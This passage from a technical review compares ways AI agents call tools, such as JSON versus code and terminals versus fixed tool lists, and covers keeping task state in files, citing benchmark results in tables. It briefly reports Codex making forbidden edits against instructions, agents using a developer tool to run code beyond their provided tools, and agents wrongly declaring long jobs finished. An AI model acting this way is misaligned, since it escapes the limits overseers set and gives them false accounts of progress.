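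Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. On 32 tasks with 7 to 48 calls each, ten of the 14 models scored 100% in both formats, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the formats for most models. GPT-5, one of the other four, completed 96.9% of the tasks with code but 71.9% with JSON. With JSON, it did worse on tasks with more than 13 calls.

Patel and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 tasks that needed more calls. With JSON, it made every call on tasks with up to 70 calls, but did so on only 75% of tasks with 72 calls and on none with 100. With code, it still made all 100. A loop over 100 countries is no longer than a loop over ten, whereas in JSON the model has to write out each call. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON too, so not every model has the same limit. A developer could also avoid the limit by splitting the list into batches,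 though this would take more turns.

The last test added irrelevant tools. Each model attempted 31 items with only the relevant function definitions available, then with 128 definitions. In a third arrangement, the model had to find its tools by browsing files. These are the averages across the 14 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Where the model found its tools | Relevant tools only | 128 tools |
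|---|---|---|
| JSON definitions in the prompt | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| Code stubs in the prompt | 72.6% | 78.1% |
| Files | 54.4% | 22.4% |

Patel and colleagues emphasize how the scores changed between the columns, and those changes favour code. JSON's score fell by 2.3 points as the prompt filled up, while code's rose by 5.5. But JSON still had the higher average with 128 tools.

The improvement from adding irrelevant tools is also odd. Patel and colleagues suggest that the fuller prompt made it easier for some models to identify the right function. However, more than 90% of the gain came from the three models that had trouble with line breaks, so these models may just have written fewer broken programs the second time. Among the other 11, code rose only from 78.9% to 79.5%, while JSON fell from 82.7% to 80.1%, so the two formats scored almost the same with the irrelevant tools included.

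The 32-point fall with files is much too large to explain this way, and every model's score declined. Patel and colleagues included the file arrangement only for comparison, so their result is better read as a warning about designs like Anthropic's than as a measurement of any product.

### When every agent can already run code

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, studied two coding agents that people already use. These were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. They prepared three versions of each agent:

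- The full version had all its usual tools, including a shell and special tools for editing files.
- The shell version could run commands and read files but had no editing tools.
- The code-only version had one tool, `execute_code`, which ran Python or shell commands in an interpreter that kept its variables.

Every version attempted two sets of tasks three times. The first set had 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and machine learning, and hidden programs graded the results. The second had 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that users had reported in open-source projects, and hidden tests checked each fix.

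The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell version for computation and the full version for bug fixes.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | Is the cost change statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | No |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | No |
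| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the changes in pass rate was significant. The costs are estimates from token counts, adjusted for whether the provider happened to have the opening prompt cached. Without that adjustment, the two significant savings were 24.4% and 17.8%.

Claude Code's extra cost on bug fixes came partly from what Yang and colleagues call edit friction. The agent can normally replace a piece of text with one call to an editing tool, but with code alone it has to write a program that makes the change. Claude Code wrote 40% more output tokens in the code-only version, and the increase tended to be larger when the edits took more text to make. Yang and colleagues estimate that the agent would have written about 4,000 extra tokens even for a repair of zero length, so editing doesn't explain the whole increase.

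Failed runs accounted for much of the rest of the extra cost. The code-only version cost 14.4% more overall, but only 4.1% more on the 49 bug fixes that all three versions usually solved. The gap was larger on harder tasks, where an agent can keep using tokens on a bug it will never fix. The code-only version was cheaper on 44 of the 100 bug fixes, but cost $2.33 more on the worst one.

Codex fixed the same bugs for less money when it wrote code instead of making structured tool calls, because its programs combined several lookups and returned less text. It averaged 17.1 tool calls per run with code, compared with 22.9 without. The model ran almost as often (18.0 times per run, compared with 18.2), so the 25% saving in input tokens didn't come from fewer turns.

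The difference came from a few very long results that the code-only version avoided. Typical results were about the same length in both versions, but the 99th percentile fell from 40,154 characters in the full version, the most that Codex's ordinary command tool returns, to 16,736 in the code-only version. In one run, the full version's broad keyword search matched unrelated data and hit the 40,154-character limit, while the code-only version searched more narrowly and got 1,514 characters. The model would have reread the longer result at every later step.

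Claude Code did not combine its lookups in this way. On bug fixes, it made 30.1 calls per run when limited to code and 27.9 with its full set of tools. The restriction therefore had opposite effects on the two agents, so a developer using a third agent would have to measure the effect on that agent.

The equal pass rates show that these agents can solve such tasks without special editing tools. All three versions could run code, since even the full version had a shell, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would do if they could only make structured calls.

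The restriction on Codex was also only an instruction, because Codex has no setting to turn off its editing tool. The agent mostly followed the instruction. In the one set of runs that Yang and colleagues checked, the code-only version made four forbidden edits, while the full version made 344 edits.

### Why the three results differ

| Experiment | What changed | What the tools returned | Could the agent correct a failed program? | Effect of code on success |
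|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, multi-tool tasks | JSON calls or programs | Real results | Yes, within ten turns | Large gain for most of the stronger models |
| Patel and colleagues | JSON calls or programs | The model's own arguments | No | Modest gain for most models, large loss for three |
| Yang and colleagues | Which other tools came with code | Real results | Yes | No significant change |

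These results are compatible if code helps mainly by letting an agent pass results from one tool to the next and correct its program when it fails. Wang and colleagues let only some of their agents do this, and found a large difference. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, agents had almost no results to pass on and no chance to correct anything. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every agent could already do both.

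Another possible explanation is that developers have trained newer models so thoroughly on structured calls that the gap seen in 2024 has closed. These three experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they used different models, tasks and harnesses.

The harness alone can greatly change how many tokens an agent uses. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared several harnesses on one software task. With the model GLM-5.2 and tools connected through MCP, every run finished the task, but one harness used about 46,000 tokens and another about 260,000. A difference between two studies may therefore come from their harnesses rather than from the use of code or JSON.

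### Newer models with working tools

Several experiments with working tools suggest that models from 2025 and 2026 often still do better writing code than making structured tool calls. Better training does not seem to have fully closed the gap.

In the mock company that Rai built, tools return data that later steps need. Rai tested structured calls and programs with two ways of presenting the tools. In one, the agent using structured calls saw all 42 definitions, while the agent writing programs searched for stubs. In the other, a small model first picked out a shortlist for either agent. These are the success rates on 119 tasks, with full descriptions of what each tool returned:

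| Model | Structured calls, all tools | Structured calls, shortlist | Programs, search | Programs, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% | 82% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36% | 56% | 56% | 67% |

Nemotron gained 19 points from a shortlist of tools alone, while still using structured calls, so much of its difficulty may have come from the long list. The same 19-point gain between the first and third columns may therefore not be due to code. Qwen improved with code but not with the shortlist.

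The two shortlist columns give a better estimate of the benefit of writing programs, because both agents start with the same tools. The gains are 16 points for Qwen, 7 for Gemma and 11 for Nemotron. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agents writing programs could fall back on structured calls after a failure, and Nemotron did so in 13% of runs.

Rai generated the 119 tasks from only 21 templates and ran each task once. Rai then compared programs with structured calls that used a shortlist, using a score that combined success, tokens and time. After allowing for the similarity between tasks from the same template, Rai found a statistically significant advantage for programs only with Qwen.

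In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used real MCP servers for financial analysis, web search, maps and code repositories. They trained two small models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to call tools from blocks of code. The larger model's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 35.3%, but the lower figure is for the untrained model, so the gain combines the effects of code and training.

They also trained models to make one call at a time, with the same training tasks, the same teacher model and the same method of filtering examples. That comparison is fairer:

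| Model | Trained on single calls | Trained on code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.2% | 35.3% |

The gain depended on the type of task. In financial analysis, which often requires an agent to filter and combine data, the larger model's score rose from 40% to 62.5%. In repository management, it scored 21.4% either way.

Two design choices may have favoured code. Du and colleagues built the training tasks so that no single tool could answer them, which gave models that write programs more useful practice. They also limited each task to 50 tool calls, apparently counting a whole block of code as one call. The version of the smaller model that wrote code ran an average of 47.6 tools per task through 20.8 visible calls, while the version that made single calls ran 26.9 tools. Doing more work per turn is a real advantage of code, but a higher limit might have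 narrowed the gap.

The mix of failures also changed. Errors while running tools fell from 22.5% of failures to 8.2%, and the agents stopped choosing the wrong tool. But answers given too early rose from 29.8% to 54.9% of failures. This rise is too large to come only from other errors becoming rarer. Du and colleagues suggest that a short, tidy result can make the model overconfident, so it skips a necessary check. In the invoice job, an agent might read "0 mismatches" and stop without checking whether the program had compared anything.

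Code's advantage is also limited on other benchmarks. Felendler and colleagues found that code and structured tool calls produced similar quality overall, but code did worse on some tasks that needed three MCP servers. Many of those failures came from a mistake in the overall plan, such as a missing branch for an unexpected case.

Most of these experiments force the agent to use one format. *E-Bench* (2026) gave 11 models an optional code tool alongside ordinary MCP tools, and several used code almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 always used it on 99% of the tasks. On tasks where a model always used code, the option sharply reduced the number of separate tool calls, and the average score over three runs often improved. This suggests that developers may not need to forbid structured calls to get the benefit of code, at least with strong models. Smaller models may handle the choice less well.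 Du and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.9% when it could use both formats and 33.3% when it could only write code blocks.

### Average success and consistency

There is much less evidence on reliability than on average success. One useful source is *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of 516 tasks in simulated apps such as Amazon, Venmo and Spotify. Its instructions are deliberately flawed, so the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information or approval. A task counts as solved only if the agent reaches the right final state and asks the necessary questions.

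The strongest models solved many more tasks with code than with structured calls. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the tasks with code and 27.3% with structured calls. GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% and 24.2%, respectively.

The benchmark also groups its tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it solves every task in it. One scenario might ask the agent to buy a shirt, with a different colour and size in each task. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 30.2% of scenarios with code and 12.2% with structured calls, so this model was more consistent with code as well as more successful on average.

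A format can raise the average success rate while making success less consistent, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on tasks with missing information show. It solved 25.5% of the tasks (about 26) with code and 18.6% (about 19) with structured calls. Yet with structured calls it solved every variant in three of the 34 scenarios, while with code its successes were more scattered and it did so in none. Three scenarios are too few to support a general conclusion, and variants of a task are not repeats of the same one.

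Ran and colleagues tested six models on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, running each model three times on the same tasks. CaveAgent, their agent that writes programs and keeps its variables, had a higher average score than structured calls in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gains were largest in retail, where Qwen3-Coder improved by 13.5 points and Kimi K2 by 10.5. Most of the airline gains were small enough to be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear difference in either part, which fits Anthropic's finding that calling tools from code left accuracy on this benchmark unchanged.

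Overall scores varied less from run to run with structured calls in eight of the 12 comparisons. This is only weak evidence that structured calls are steadier, because three runs give a rough estimate of variation and an overall score can stay the same while the tasks solved change. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68% in all three airline runs with CaveAgent. Its pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, could be anywhere from 68%, if it solved the same tasks each time, down to 4%, if it failed a different 32% of the tasks in each run with no overlap.

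Yang and colleagues counted the tasks on which all nine runs, three for each version of the agent, had the same outcome. The versions can differ in pass^3 only on the remaining tasks. For Codex, the nine runs agreed on 94.6% of the computation tasks, so the difference there is at most 5.4 points. For Claude Code, they agreed on 74% of the bug fixes, so the difference could be up to 26 points. The paper doesn't report consistency separately for each version.

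*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) measured reliability more fully by running each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by the share of tasks it solved in every run. However, the experiment compared models rather than ways of calling tools.

None of the comparisons between code and structured calls reports pass^k for each format. Yang and colleagues have released records of their individual runs, so anyone could calculate pass^3 for each version of their agents, but every version could run code, so the scores wouldn't compare the two formats. A task-by-task breakdown of Ran and colleagues' three runs would come closer to showing whether one format is more reliable.

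## A general terminal compared with a fixed set of tools

The experiments so far mostly compared two ways of writing the same requests. An agent's success also depends on which requests it can make. Suppose a supplier disputes an invoice, and the accountant wants the agent to put the payment on hold. An agent that has only `get_invoice` and `find_entry` can't do this, whether it writes JSON or Python, because neither tool changes anything.

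If the accounting platform has an API, an agent with a shell can send requests to it using the standard command `curl`. If the agent doesn't know the right web address, it can search the documentation, or try a likely address and read any error message. The agent can use any part of the API that its login allows, including parts for which no developer built a tool.

With a fixed list of tools, the model has less to work out, and people can read the list to see what the agent is meant to do. The broad access of a terminal also carries more risk.

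However, an experimenter can widen an agent's access without giving it a shell or letting it write code. A structured tool such as `api_call(method, path, body, query)` can send any ordinary request to a platform's API.

### Three kinds of agent on business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks on three business platforms. ServiceNow, made by the researchers' employer, handles requests to IT departments (330 tasks). GitLab hosts software projects (192 tasks), and ERPNext keeps records of sales, stock and staff (207 tasks). Typical tasks were to create a user, sort a list of incidents or invoice a customer, and most needed only a few API requests.

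Each of four models worked as three kinds of agent:

- The tool-list agent made structured calls to an open-source MCP server, which had 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext.
- The terminal agent, called StarShell, ran shell commands and could read and write files. In the main test it had the platform's address and login details but no documentation.
- The browser agent clicked and typed on the platform's web pages, using 21 browser tools.

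Bechard and colleagues restored the platform to the same state before each task, and a program checked the resulting records or the agent's answer.

| Model | Agent | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | Overall | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tool list | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| | Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| | Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
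| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tool list | 16.1% | 46.8% | 68.9% | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| | Terminal | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| | Browser | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tool list | 18.5% | 47.9% | 62.8% | 38.8% | $0.23 |
| | Terminal | 77.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| | Browser | 69.4% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% | $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool list | 14.2% | 48.9% | 62.8% | 37.1% | $0.11 |
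| | Terminal | 78.5% | 79.8% | 73.9% | 77.5% | $0.09 |
| | Browser | 62.1% | 84.6% | 65.2% | 68.9% | $0.69 |

Terminal agents solved about twice as many tasks as tool-list agents with every model. Bechard and colleagues ran most combinations only once, but when they repeated two parts of the experiment three times, success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.2 points. The overall gaps of 35 to 40 points are far too large to be noise.

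Terminal agents cost slightly less than tool-list agents with GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the paper's own totals, although the paper describes tool-list agents as consistently the cheapest. Terminal agents cost much less per solved task with three of the models and about 5% more with Opus.

The number of tools was a poor predictor of success. Tool-list agents did worst on ServiceNow, with 83 tools, and best on ERPNext, with seven. ERPNext's tools are general, so `create_document` can create a customer, an invoice or a project, whereas the ServiceNow server has a separate tool for each type of record. The platforms and tasks also differ, so this comparison alone can't show that general tools caused the better results.

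Terminal agents also solved more tasks than tool-list agents when they ran on two smaller open-weight models. Qwen-3.6-27B solved 54.5% of the tasks with a terminal and 31.9% with a tool list, and Gemma-4-31B solved 46.1% and 23.4%. A prepared list still seems to reduce how much a weaker model has to do, because these two models scored only 5 and 14 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro with a tool list, compared with 23 and 31 points below it with a terminal.

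### How much of the gap is missing coverage

Many tasks had no suitable tool. For example, the ServiceNow server had no tools for ordering from the company's catalog, reading a dashboard chart or acting as another user. Gaps like these affected 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. The GitLab server lacked tools for 65 tasks, although some of these needed only a setting that Bechard and colleagues had left off. The ERPNext server couldn't delete records, which ruled out ten more tasks.

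That leaves 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle do:

| Model | Tool list | Terminal | Gap on these 444 tasks | Gap on all 729 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 72.7% | 21.1 points | 39.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0% | 78.8% | 18.8 points | 39.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 75.2% | 15.3 points | 34.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 78.3% | 21.5 points | 40.4 points |

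The gap roughly halves. The published rates imply that about 70% of the extra tasks the terminal agents completed had no suitable tool.

Most of the remaining gap was on ServiceNow, where tool-list agents solved 24% to 39% of the common tasks and terminal agents solved 76% to 87%. The difference was 4 to 13 points on GitLab and 3 to 8 points on ERPNext.

Missing arguments explain some of this. A tool for creating incidents may accept only a few fields, while the API accepts dozens. If the task requires a field that the tool leaves out, the agent can't complete it. Of the 50 ServiceNow form-filling tasks, 30 had a matching tool, yet tool-list agents solved an average of only 2% of the 50, while terminal agents solved 89%.

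Some of the ServiceNow gap may also reflect the terminal agent's better instructions rather than better access. Of the 120 common ServiceNow tasks, 80 asked for a filtered or sorted list, which an agent could give as a web address that opens the list already filtered or sorted. The terminal agent's instructions included worked examples of ServiceNow's syntax for filters and sort orders, but the tool-list agent's did not.

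Bechard and colleagues also tested Sonnet and Opus with only the `api_call` tool, without a shell or files. Sonnet solved 73.5% of all 729 tasks and Opus 79.2%, each slightly more than with a terminal. On ServiceNow, Sonnet solved 72.6% of tasks with this one tool, compared with 11.5% with 83 tools. Using the single tool instead of a terminal also reduced the cost per task from $0.56 to $0.15 for Sonnet and from $1.22 to $0.25 for Opus.

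This is the most informative result in the study because the `api_call` agent still made one structured call at a time. Unrestricted access to the API was enough to close the gap, and the shell, the files and the ability to write programs did not measurably improve success. The caveat about instructions still applies, since the `api_call` agent's instructions also contained an example address for a sorted list.

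Bechard and colleagues argue that a terminal would still help with larger jobs, but the tasks in their study were too small to test this. The token calculations for the invoice job also suggest that it would help.

A fixed set of tools can also allow more than it appears to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents given such a set used a developer tool, `create_script_include`, to run their own code on the platform's server and reach data that no other tool provided.

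Wider access made agents more successful, but not dependable. The ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten variants each, such as ten different incidents to create. These are the shares of task types in which an agent solved all ten variants:

| Model | Tool list | Terminal | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 45.5% | 15.2% |
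| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 33.3% | 12.1% |

The tool-list agents never solved all ten variants of any task type, even among the 12 types that the tool list covered. Terminal agents did best at ordering from the catalog and filling in forms, but they never solved all ten variants of any type that required reading or calculating a value shown on the screen.

### Ordering an iPad

One task was to order an iPad Pro from ServiceNow's catalog. The tool-list agent found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The browser agent reached the catalog page, which ServiceNow embeds inside another page, but took many costly steps without completing the order.

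The terminal agent made two kinds of mistakes: it sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, which returned "404" errors, and it sent orders with faulty quotation marks. It recovered by writing the order to a temporary file and trying other addresses until one worked, at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

The quoting mistake is easy to make in a shell. A command like this one looks correct:

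```bash
eval curl $LOGIN -d '{"quantity":1}' "$ADDRESS"
```

`eval` makes the shell interpret the command twice. The first pass removes the single quotes and the second removes the double quotes, so the server receives `{quantity:1}`, which isn't valid JSON. If the agent saves the data in a file and writes `-d @order.json`, `curl` reads the file directly and the double quotes stay in place.

Some of this trouble came from the agent's instructions, which said to use `eval` so that the login details would expand correctly. The instructions also included an example of a request that creates a record, and it loses its quotes in the same way. An `api_call` agent doesn't have this problem because it doesn't write shell commands, which may be one reason it cost less.

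Such errors were common but rarely made a task fail. Across the study, the platforms rejected 31% of the terminal agents' attempts to make changes, compared with 2% for tool-list agents. But when Bechard and colleagues examined Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, they found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks. The terminal agent could usually read an error message and try something else, whereas the tool-list agent had no way to order the iPad, however many times it retried.

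### When documentation helps

Bechard and colleagues also gave terminal agents a folder of each platform's official documentation. The documentation made little difference overall. Sonnet's success rate fell from 72.7% to 71.8%, and Opus's rose from 78.7% to 79.2%. But the effect on Sonnet varied by platform, with its success rate falling 6.3 points on ServiceNow and rising 4.7 points on ERPNext.

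Documentation can mislead an agent, as it did when Sonnet had to order a laptop. Without documentation, Sonnet explored the API, found an address called `order_now`, and placed the order correctly in seven tool calls, despite two quoting errors. With documentation, it spent 12 of its 19 calls searching and reading, then followed the official procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. The order was valid but lacked the software options that the task required.

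One ERPNext task was to let a customer receive invoices without a prior sales order. The relevant field, `so_required`, was set to 0. An agent without documentation took this to mean that no sales order was required and left it unchanged, but the field must be 1 to allow such invoices. Another agent had documentation that mentioned exceptions for individual customers, which led it to look up the field's full label and set the field to 1.

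Both agents could make the necessary request, but only one had information about what the field meant. ERPNext is also the least widely used of the three platforms, so the models' training data may have contained less about it.

### Where a browser reaches further

Browser agents beat terminal agents on GitLab with every model, by 1.7 to 10.1 points. They did better at actions that take one click on a page, such as following a user, because a terminal agent first has to find the right ID numbers. They also did better when GitLab displayed an answer that a terminal agent had to calculate, such as who had contributed most to a project.

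The clearest failure of terminal agents was on ServiceNow tasks that asked an administrator to act as another user. Terminal agents solved none of these, while browser agents solved 95%. The terminal agent found what looked like the right address and received a success message, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser. None of the terminal agents worked out how to copy them.

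With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent couldn't. An agent that always chose the right tool for the task would have solved 89.1% of them. But when Sonnet had both, it solved 72.1%, slightly fewer than with either alone. It used the browser for 82% of its tool calls and often ran out of turns clicking through filters that one API request could have set. Opus chose better and solved 83.0%, the highest ServiceNow score in the study.

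### From special tools to a plain shell

A shell already lets a coding agent make any change to a folder of code, so special tools can only make the work easier.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave models a set of commands designed for them to use alongside the ordinary shell. The agent could view 100 lines of a file at a time, search for text and replace a range of lines. After each edit it saw the new version, and the software rejected edits that contained syntax errors.

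With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0% of 300 bugs from SWE-bench. An agent with only a shell fixed 7.3%, so the reported gain was 10.7 points. But only the first agent had seen a worked example. When the shell agent saw one too, it fixed 11.0%, which reduced the gain to 7 points. When neither agent saw one, the gain was 9 points.

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, because the model had to rewrite whole files or use shell commands that changed text without showing the result. A search tool that showed one match at a time did worse than no search tool at all (12.0% compared with 15.7%), because the agent tended to step through every match.

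The same team later dropped the special commands. The core of its mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, and the model gets only a shell. It scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, in July 2025, according to the SWE-bench website. The project's PyPI page later reported more than 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. According to the same page, more capable models no longer need many of the special interfaces. Since version 2, the model has sent its shell commands through structured tool calls, according to SWE-bench, so mini-SWE-agent now combines general shell access with a structured format.

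Scores have since approached the maximum. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as solving 97.0% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI, which tests AI models, has stopped running new models on the benchmark because it no longer distinguishes between them well.

The rise from 18% to 97% mainly reflects better models, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A fairer question is how one model does with different harnesses, and the Vals AI ranking includes two such cases:

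| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The plain shell scored highest with both models but also cost the most. The runs may have differed in other settings, such as how long the model reasoned, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Hong Yang and colleagues controlled for such differences in their `execute_code` experiment and found no significant change in pass rates. Similarly, the developer Schmid (2026) reports in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* that an agent completed about as many tasks with only a shell and a media viewer as it had with its original, larger set of tools.

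The rest of the setup still affects how well agents perform. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that scores improved significantly after the group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026. The choice of shell program also matters. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that agents did better with tmux than with GNU screen, both of which manage terminal sessions, largely because tmux's commands are less prone to error.

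### Vercel's data agent

The web company Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers employees' questions by writing SQL queries to a database. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, a Vercel post from December 2025, describes how engineers replaced most of d0's tools with a shell. The text of the post mentions a single remaining tool, but the code in it shows a reduction from 17 tools to two, one for shell commands and one for SQL. The agent now searches a folder of files that describe the company's data, then writes its query.

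Vercel compared the two versions on five questions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

A difference of one question in five could easily be due to chance. The step counts are also inconsistent. Vercel reports that the old version took 100 steps on the question it failed, which alone would make its average over five questions at least 20, so the published average of 12 must exclude some steps.

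The engineers let the agent learn about the data by reading the original files instead of summaries from special tools. Both versions could run SQL, so this change did not widen the range of queries the agent could make. The engineers removed detailed instructions and checks at the same time, so the shell may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Vercel attributes the success partly to the files, which are consistently named and clearly define each measure. It warns that if the data were badly documented, an agent with direct access to the files would only produce bad queries faster.

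## Keeping the state of a long task in files

Vercel's engineers wrote the files that their agent reads. An agent can also write files for itself as it works, so that it can stop partway through a long job and continue later with an empty context. These files matter only until the job is done, unlike notes that an agent keeps for future jobs.

### How long jobs fail when the context holds everything

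The simplest problem is size. If each result in the invoice job takes 2,000 tokens, the 800 results for 400 invoices come to 1.6 million tokens, which is more than most models can read at once.

Summaries make room in the model's context window but lose details. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a particular instruction, such as "ignore differences under one euro". The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a lost instruction stays lost. The chance that the instruction survives ten summaries is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

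Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes two ways an agent failed when building a large web application over many sessions, even with compaction. Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what it had been doing. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session sometimes saw that much of the application existed and declared the job finished.

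In a later post, Anthropic also reports that some models start wrapping up before the context window is full, when they estimate that they are near the limit. It calls this behavior "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was so strong that compaction alone did not fix it.

A crash can destroy the whole conversation. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic's hosted service at first kept the harness, the sandbox and the record of the session in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the record to storage outside both the harness and the sandbox. If a harness crashes now, a new one reads the record and resumes from the last event. The saved record is still as long as the original conversation, so the agent has to choose which parts to read.

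### The cycle in the invoice job

An agent that keeps its state in files repeats a cycle. It writes down its plan and results, clears or shortens its context, rereads the files it needs, checks them against the outside world, and continues. For the invoice job, its folder might look like this:

```text
invoice-job/
  plan.md          rules for comparing invoices, order of work
  progress.json    short account of where the job stands
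  invoices.txt     all 400 invoice numbers
  results.jsonl    one line for each invoice checked
  check.py         program that checks a batch
```

After two of the four sessions, `progress.json` might contain this:

```json
{
  "finished": "A-1001 to A-1200",
  "next_step": "run check.py on A-1201 to A-1300",
  "open_questions": ["A-1147: does it replace an earlier invoice?"]
}
```

The model writes `progress.json`, and the program writes `results.jsonl` as it checks each invoice. The results file lists both matches and mismatches, so the unchecked invoices are those in `invoices.txt` that have no result yet. The first invoice program listed unchecked invoices in a separate file, which could become inconsistent with the results after a crash.

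The agent has to save its state before it loses its context. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), when the context is nearly full, the harness instructs the agent to update `CONTINUATION.md` in its next action. This file is limited to 8,192 bytes. In the published examples, the agent records its objective, its main evidence, the paths of other useful files and its next action.

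The harness then checks that the agent changed the file and didn't leave it empty, but not that the notes are accurate or complete. Once the file passes, the harness replaces the conversation with the original instructions and the file's path. The agent still has to open the file to recover its notes.

An interruption may also come without warning. Anthropic therefore automatically adds an instruction to the prompt when Claude has the tool for managing a folder of notes. According to the tool's documentation, *Memory tool*, the instruction tells the model to look in the folder before doing anything else, record progress as it goes, and "ASSUME INTERRUPTION".

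### A crash and a restart

Suppose the machine loses power during the third session, while `check.py` is writing the result for the sixtieth invoice of the batch. The agent could recover like this:

1. The harness starts a new session. Its prompt contains the general instructions and the path of the job folder, but nothing from the lost conversation.
2. The agent reads `plan.md` and `progress.json`. The progress file is out of date, since it still lists the whole third batch as the next step.
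3. The agent opens `results.jsonl` and finds 259 complete lines and half of another. It deletes the broken line.
4. It compares the results with `invoices.txt`. There are 141 invoices left, 41 of them in the current batch.
5. It fetches a few of the finished invoices again, to make sure that the saved results are right and that nobody has changed the invoices since.
6. It runs `check.py` on the remaining 41 invoices and updates `progress.json`.

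The agent has to repeat the work on only one invoice. It would have repeated 60 with `progress.json` alone and 260 with no files. It can trust the results file over the progress file because the program adds a line only after making a comparison, while the model updates its progress notes only now and then.

For software, the check in the fifth step usually means starting the program and seeing whether it works. The training company JR Academy recommends doing this at the start of every session, because new code can hide an existing fault.

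### Choosing what returns to the context

A folder can grow far beyond what the model can read, so something has to select from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, left most of this to the harness. Before every step, it builds a new prompt from a snapshot of the working folder and the agent's last ten actions. Earlier actions drop out, and the files become the authoritative record of the job. In the paper's notation, the context at step *t* is

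c_t = g(F_t, a_(t−k), …, a_(t−1)),

where F_t is the set of files, the a terms are recent actions, k is 10, and g is the fixed procedure that builds the prompt. The number of actions in the prompt stops growing after ten steps. The prompt as a whole stays bounded only if g also keeps the snapshot short as files accumulate. To keep long documents out of it, the agent sends a question about a document to a separate model call, which returns only the answer.

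Yu and colleagues asked agents to read 80 academic papers, summarize each one and rate its relevance. They counted how many papers received a summary with some content beyond the title and publication details. They also ran a version without file state, which relied on a compressed history in the prompt. The table gives average coverage over repeated runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

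| Model | With file state | With compressed history |
|---|---|---|
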